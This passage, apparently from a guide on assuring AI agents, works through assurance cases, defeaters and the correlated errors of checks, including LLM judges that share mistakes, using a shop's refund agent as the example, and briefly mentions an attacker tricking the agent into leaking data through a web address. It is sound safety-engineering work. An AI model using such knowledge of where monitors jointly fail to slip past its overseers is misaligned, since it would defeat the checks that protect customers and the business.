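A check that provides almost no evidence may still be worth having. Schneier later defended some security theater, including the electronic tags that hospitals attach to newborn babies. Strangers very rarely abduct babies from hospitals, but he thought the tags were worthwhile because they are cheap and calm parents whose fear far exceeds the danger.

Weak checks may also deter carelessness. An engineer who expects an auditor to ask about the refund agent's permissions may remove the unnecessary ones beforehand, and the auditor will then find nothing. A signature can make someone legally responsible for a decision, which may encourage them to take more care. But holding a manager responsible can be unfair if they had 20 seconds to consider each refund.

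The habits a company forms while preparing for a certificate may matter most in the long run. It has to list its agents, decide who is in charge of each and start keeping logs, which make better checks possible later.

These benefits make sound systems more common, which justifies a higher prior probability that a system is sound, but they do not make passing the check more informative. A weak check may also discourage people from looking further. Once the Nimrod had a safety case, officials had less reason to commission another examination of the compartment where the fire later started.

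We can measure whether a check deters or improves anything. As AIUC-1 spreads, insurers will accumulate records of what certified agents cost them. If claims are much lower than for similar uncertified agents, after adjusting for careful companies being more likely to apply, that will be good evidence for the scheme.

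## Combining several kinds of evidence in one argument

A gate in the payment service can support a claim about refunds, but not one about misleading statements. Reading a sample of conversations can show that misleading statements are uncommon, but not that they never happen. The shop needs both kinds of evidence, and somebody has to check that its gates, scans and samples together support what it tells customers. Safety engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case.

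### The parts of a case

The claim "The refund agent keeps to our rules" is too vague to test. Whoever writes the case replaces it with more precise claims and divides these into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model cases for autonomous systems that use machine learning, also want an argument at each step for why the evidence justifies the claim. A claim made without justification is an assumption.

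A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Suppose the shop claims that it paid no large refund without approval last month, and supports this by comparing its bank payments with the approvals. A $620 payment with no approval would be a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim is false. A second bank account that nobody had checked would be an undercutting defeater, because the claim might still be true but the evidence would no longer support it.

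The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter kind of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. It separates what the evidence is from what it means. "Readers marked none of 3,000 conversations as misleading" describes the evidence, while "the agent rarely misleads customers" interprets it. To move from the description to the interpretation, the author has to state the conditions that make the step sound, such as random selection of the conversations and readers who recognise misleading statements. Bloomfield and Rushby call these conditions a sideclaim, which also needs evidence.

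In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Whoever writes the assurance case must answer each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument), change the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt too small to matter. Small doubts can add up, so the writer must also count them. Ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable where 100 would not.

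*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One doubt is about the evidence that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. If nobody can resolve a significant doubt, the case fails. But the method has no numerical threshold for "significant", so its users have to choose one.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they recommend trusting it as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can verify. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) accordingly calls for assurance to focus on the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". Such components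 work well for boundary A (no refund above $500 without a recorded approval) but help less with boundary C (no misleading statement to a customer), because no simple component can recognise a misleading statement.

### Whether a case only confirms what its author believes

The main objection to assurance cases is that the author starts with the conclusion and then looks for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. The Nimrod's safety case, written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, shows how much harm the bias can do.

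A high confidence figure can hide how little the tests contributed to it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented probabilities in which a program passes its tests and the assessor ends up 99.5 percent confident that it is correct. But an incorrect program would also have passed a third of the time, partly because the method for judging the test results might be wrong. The assumptions already implied 98.5 percent confidence before any tests, so the tests added only one percentage point.

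Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, accept that the concern is valid and reply that the best defence is vigorous, sceptical debate. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the method encourages this by requiring authors to actively look for defeaters and by letting them write counterclaims or a whole counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

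An assurance case is only as good as the people who argue it. An author can make a case look thorough by filling it with weak defeaters (objections to its argument) and answering them all. The developer should have someone who gains nothing from the launch argue against the case, and could test its reviewers by hiding a serious flaw in a copy to see whether they find it. With those precautions, an assurance case is still better than a collection of test reports, because a critic can see which assumption to challenge.

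### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Suppose the refund agent tries to disclose personal data 1,000 times a month, and two checks each miss at most 1 percent of these attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 0.01 percent, or about one missed attempt every ten months. This is right only if the checks miss attempts independently. If both miss the same attempts, together they can miss up to 1 percent, or ten attempts a month.

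Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two checks that each miss exactly 1 percent:

| Correlation | Both miss | Missed attempts a month |
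|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percent | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 percent | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 percent | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 percent | 5 |
| 1 | 1 percent | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, makes joint misses eleven times as common as multiplication suggests.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing leaves 5 percent doubt about a claim and code analysis leaves 10 percent. If the doubts are independent, together they leave 0.5 percent, or 99.5 percent confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by the assessor's confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient. If that is 90 percent, the total falls to about 89.5 percent. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95 percent, and the testing is no weaker if the analysis duplicates it. Still, the example shows how heavily an argument from two methods depends on evidence that they differ.

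### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Some systems compare only two programs. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two wing-flap programs disconnected the system, and on a Swedish railway a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither voting nor comparison helps if the programs make the same mistake.

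*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults.

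Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but on some inputs eight failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent.

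Although the students had not copied from one another, they made mistakes in the same places, seemingly because those parts of the problem were hard. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of misrepresenting it. Other researchers have since replicated the main result, though the share of common faults varied.

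In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors. Shape of Code gives these figures for inputs on which two or more programs failed:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

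The AI agents' programs failed together less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they did so about 70 times as often as independence would predict, compared with ten times for the students. The totals are nearly the same in all three languages, which suggests that changing the language did little to make the mistakes more diverse.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

A team that uses one language model to check another relies on the two making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent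 of the questions that both got wrong.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula that reduces repeated test scenarios to an effective sample size. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91 percent of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so the panel might do better on clearer questions. But this disagreement makes the task a fairly close match for boundary C, where careful people disagree too.

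Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, and the answer key may be wrong on some of them. Still, no vote among these models could have produced an answer marked correct on those problems.

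People often recommend choosing a checker from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that used the internal activations of 15 open models to judge whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Accuracy also mattered, because a less accurate checker can cancel the benefit of diversity.

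Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one.

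The shop can measure dependence more directly by giving both checks the same planted violations. If none of 300 violations gets past both checks, the joint miss rate is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent, the rate obtained by multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates, would take about 30,000 violations with no joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby call it "simplistic" to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000.

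Multiplication is valid if the second probability is conditional on the first event. Bensalem and colleagues combine layers of protection this way, using the chance that each layer works given that the earlier ones did. For the shop, the second number should be the share of violations missed by the first check that the second also misses. If the first check misses 1 percent of violations and the second misses 30 percent of those, both miss 0.3 percent. Bensalem and colleagues regard estimating such probabilities from traces that depend on one another as an unsolved problem.

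### The case for boundary A

The shop's claim is that no single refund above $500 leaves its account without a recorded approval. The argument needs the four premises of an enforced guarantee, each with its own evidence:

| Premise | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the gate | A list of every account and program that can pay refunds, and a match in the gate's log for every refund on the bank's list | A second bank account |
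| The gate implements the rule | Tests of the rule, and a code review by an engineer who did not write it | A refund in another currency that the gate reads as dollars |
| The gate's information is true | Approvals come only from managers' accounts that the agent cannot use, and managers check a monthly list of their approvals | A manager who confirms approvals without reading them |
| Nobody can alter the gate or switch it off | The agent has no access to the gate's server, and two people must approve any change | An administrator's password in a file that the agent can read |

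For each order, the gate is either waiting for an approval or holding an unused one, and it can receive an approval, a large refund request or anything else, so six tests of the rule cover every combination. The shop should also test amounts just above and below $500, and two simultaneous requests that try to use the same approval.

The third premise needs the most care because the gate and the monthly comparison with the bank both rely on the approval records, so neither would catch a fault that creates false approvals. Only the managers can catch that fault, so the shop adds a few invented approvals to each manager's list to identify anyone who confirms approvals without checking them.

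This argument requires all four premises to hold, so the doubts about them add up. If an assessor has a 1 percent doubt about each, the total doubt is at most 4 percent, however the four are related. The assessor can then be at least 96 percent confident that the gate blocks every forbidden refund. The remaining doubt is the chance that the argument is wrong somewhere, not the share of forbidden refunds that get through.

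### The case for boundary B

Boundary B forbids sending personal data to anyone not entitled to it. The shop starts with a gate that lets the agent send messages only to the open chat or the email address on the order. The agent also has no tool for fetching web pages, because an attacker could trick it into putting a customer's details in a web address. With evidence for the same four premises, the shop can claim that the agent never sends data anywhere except the chat and that email address. But the agent could still give one customer another customer's personal data.

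A program scans every outgoing message for names, addresses and card numbers that belong to anyone except the recipient. It caught all 300 planted disclosures, so its sensitivity to such details is above 99 percent, and it found no disclosures in the month's 200,000 conversations.

The scan can't recognise paraphrases, so people have to look for those. Reading conversations at random would waste most of their time, because the agent starts afresh with each customer and can disclose another customer's data only if it has opened that customer's record or the recipient has supplied the data. According to the logs, it opened another customer's record in 6,000 conversations, for example because two customers had the same surname. Reviewers read 3,000 of these, chosen at random, and found no disclosure. They had caught 80 percent of the paraphrases planted to test them.

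The shop now has two limits to add. To keep the total at 95 percent confidence, it calculates each at 97.5 percent, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 3.7:

- For details that the scan can recognise, 3.7/(200,000 × 0.99) of 200,000 conversations is about 3.7 a month.
- For paraphrases, 3.7/(3,000 × 0.8) of 6,000 conversations is about 9.3 a month.

The total is 13 conversations a month. If the reviewers had picked their 3,000 from all the conversations, the limit for paraphrases alone would have been about 310.

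This leaves out people who pass the identity check under somebody else's name, because their conversations may look normal. The shop could write to a sample of account holders and ask whether a conversation was theirs. Until it does, it has no evidence about these cases and must exclude them from its claim.

### The case for boundary C

The shop has no gate for boundary C, so it needs a rate claim. It draws 3,000 of the month's conversations at random, and people label each one using a written definition of a misleading statement. In tests with planted examples, these labelers caught 90 percent of misleading statements. If they find none in the sample, the 95 percent upper confidence bound is 3/(3,000 × 0.9), or about 0.11 percent, which is about 220 conversations a month. If they find one, the bound rises to about 350 conversations.

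These figures hold only if the 90 percent is known. If it comes from a perfect score on only 30 planted examples, the bound rises to about 280 conversations.

Having a second reader check each conversation would lower the bound only from about 220 to 200, even if the two readers' misses were independent, giving a joint sensitivity of 99 percent. If they missed the same cases, the bound would not fall at all. The second reader could instead spend those hours labeling another 3,000 conversations, which would halve the bound to about 110 if those were clean too.

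### Keeping the case up to date

After launch, readers continue to label 100 random conversations a day. The shop feeds the results into a sequential alarm, which it can check daily without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The shop tolerates one detected misleading statement in 1,000 conversations and treats one in 200 as a serious problem. If the rate rose to one in 200, the alarm would typically sound after about 800 conversations, or eight days. The shop needs no such calculation for boundary A, since one large refund without an approval refutes the claim.

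Some changes should lead to new tests before any alarm sounds:

| Change | Boundary A | Boundary B | Boundary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language model or prompt | No new tests | New scan and sample | New sample |
| New tool | Check whether it can move money | Check whether it can send data; new scan and sample | New sample |
| New version of the payment service | Repeat the gate's tests | No new tests | No new tests |
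| New returns policy | No new tests | No new tests | New definition and sample |

The shop also restarts the alarm after any change that requires a new sample for boundary C.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions of a case still hold. For boundary B, a useful indicator is the number of conversations in which the agent opens another customer's record. If that number rises from 6,000 to 12,000 a month, the limit for paraphrases doubles even though the agent is no more error-prone.

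### What the shop may publish

If all the evidence comes out as described, the shop may publish one sentence about each boundary.

The statement for A is "Our payment service refuses any single refund above $500 that lacks a manager's recorded approval, whatever our AI agent requests. We last verified this on December 1, 2026."

The claim for B is, "In November, our AI agent could send messages only to the customer's chat or the email address on the order. We are 95 percent confident that it gave one customer's personal data to another in no more than 13 per 200,000 conversations on average that month, not counting conversations in which someone passed our identity check under a false name."

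The statement for C is "Our reviewers found no misleading statement in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from November. Allowing for any they missed, we are 95 percent confident that our AI agent misled customers in no more than 1 conversation in 900."

The shop's evidence does not justify publishing the statement "We have checked 200,000 conversations, and our AI agent never leaks personal data or misleads customers." The scan covered 200,000 conversations but looked only for certain personal details. The evidence is consistent with 13 disclosures and 220 misleading conversations a month.
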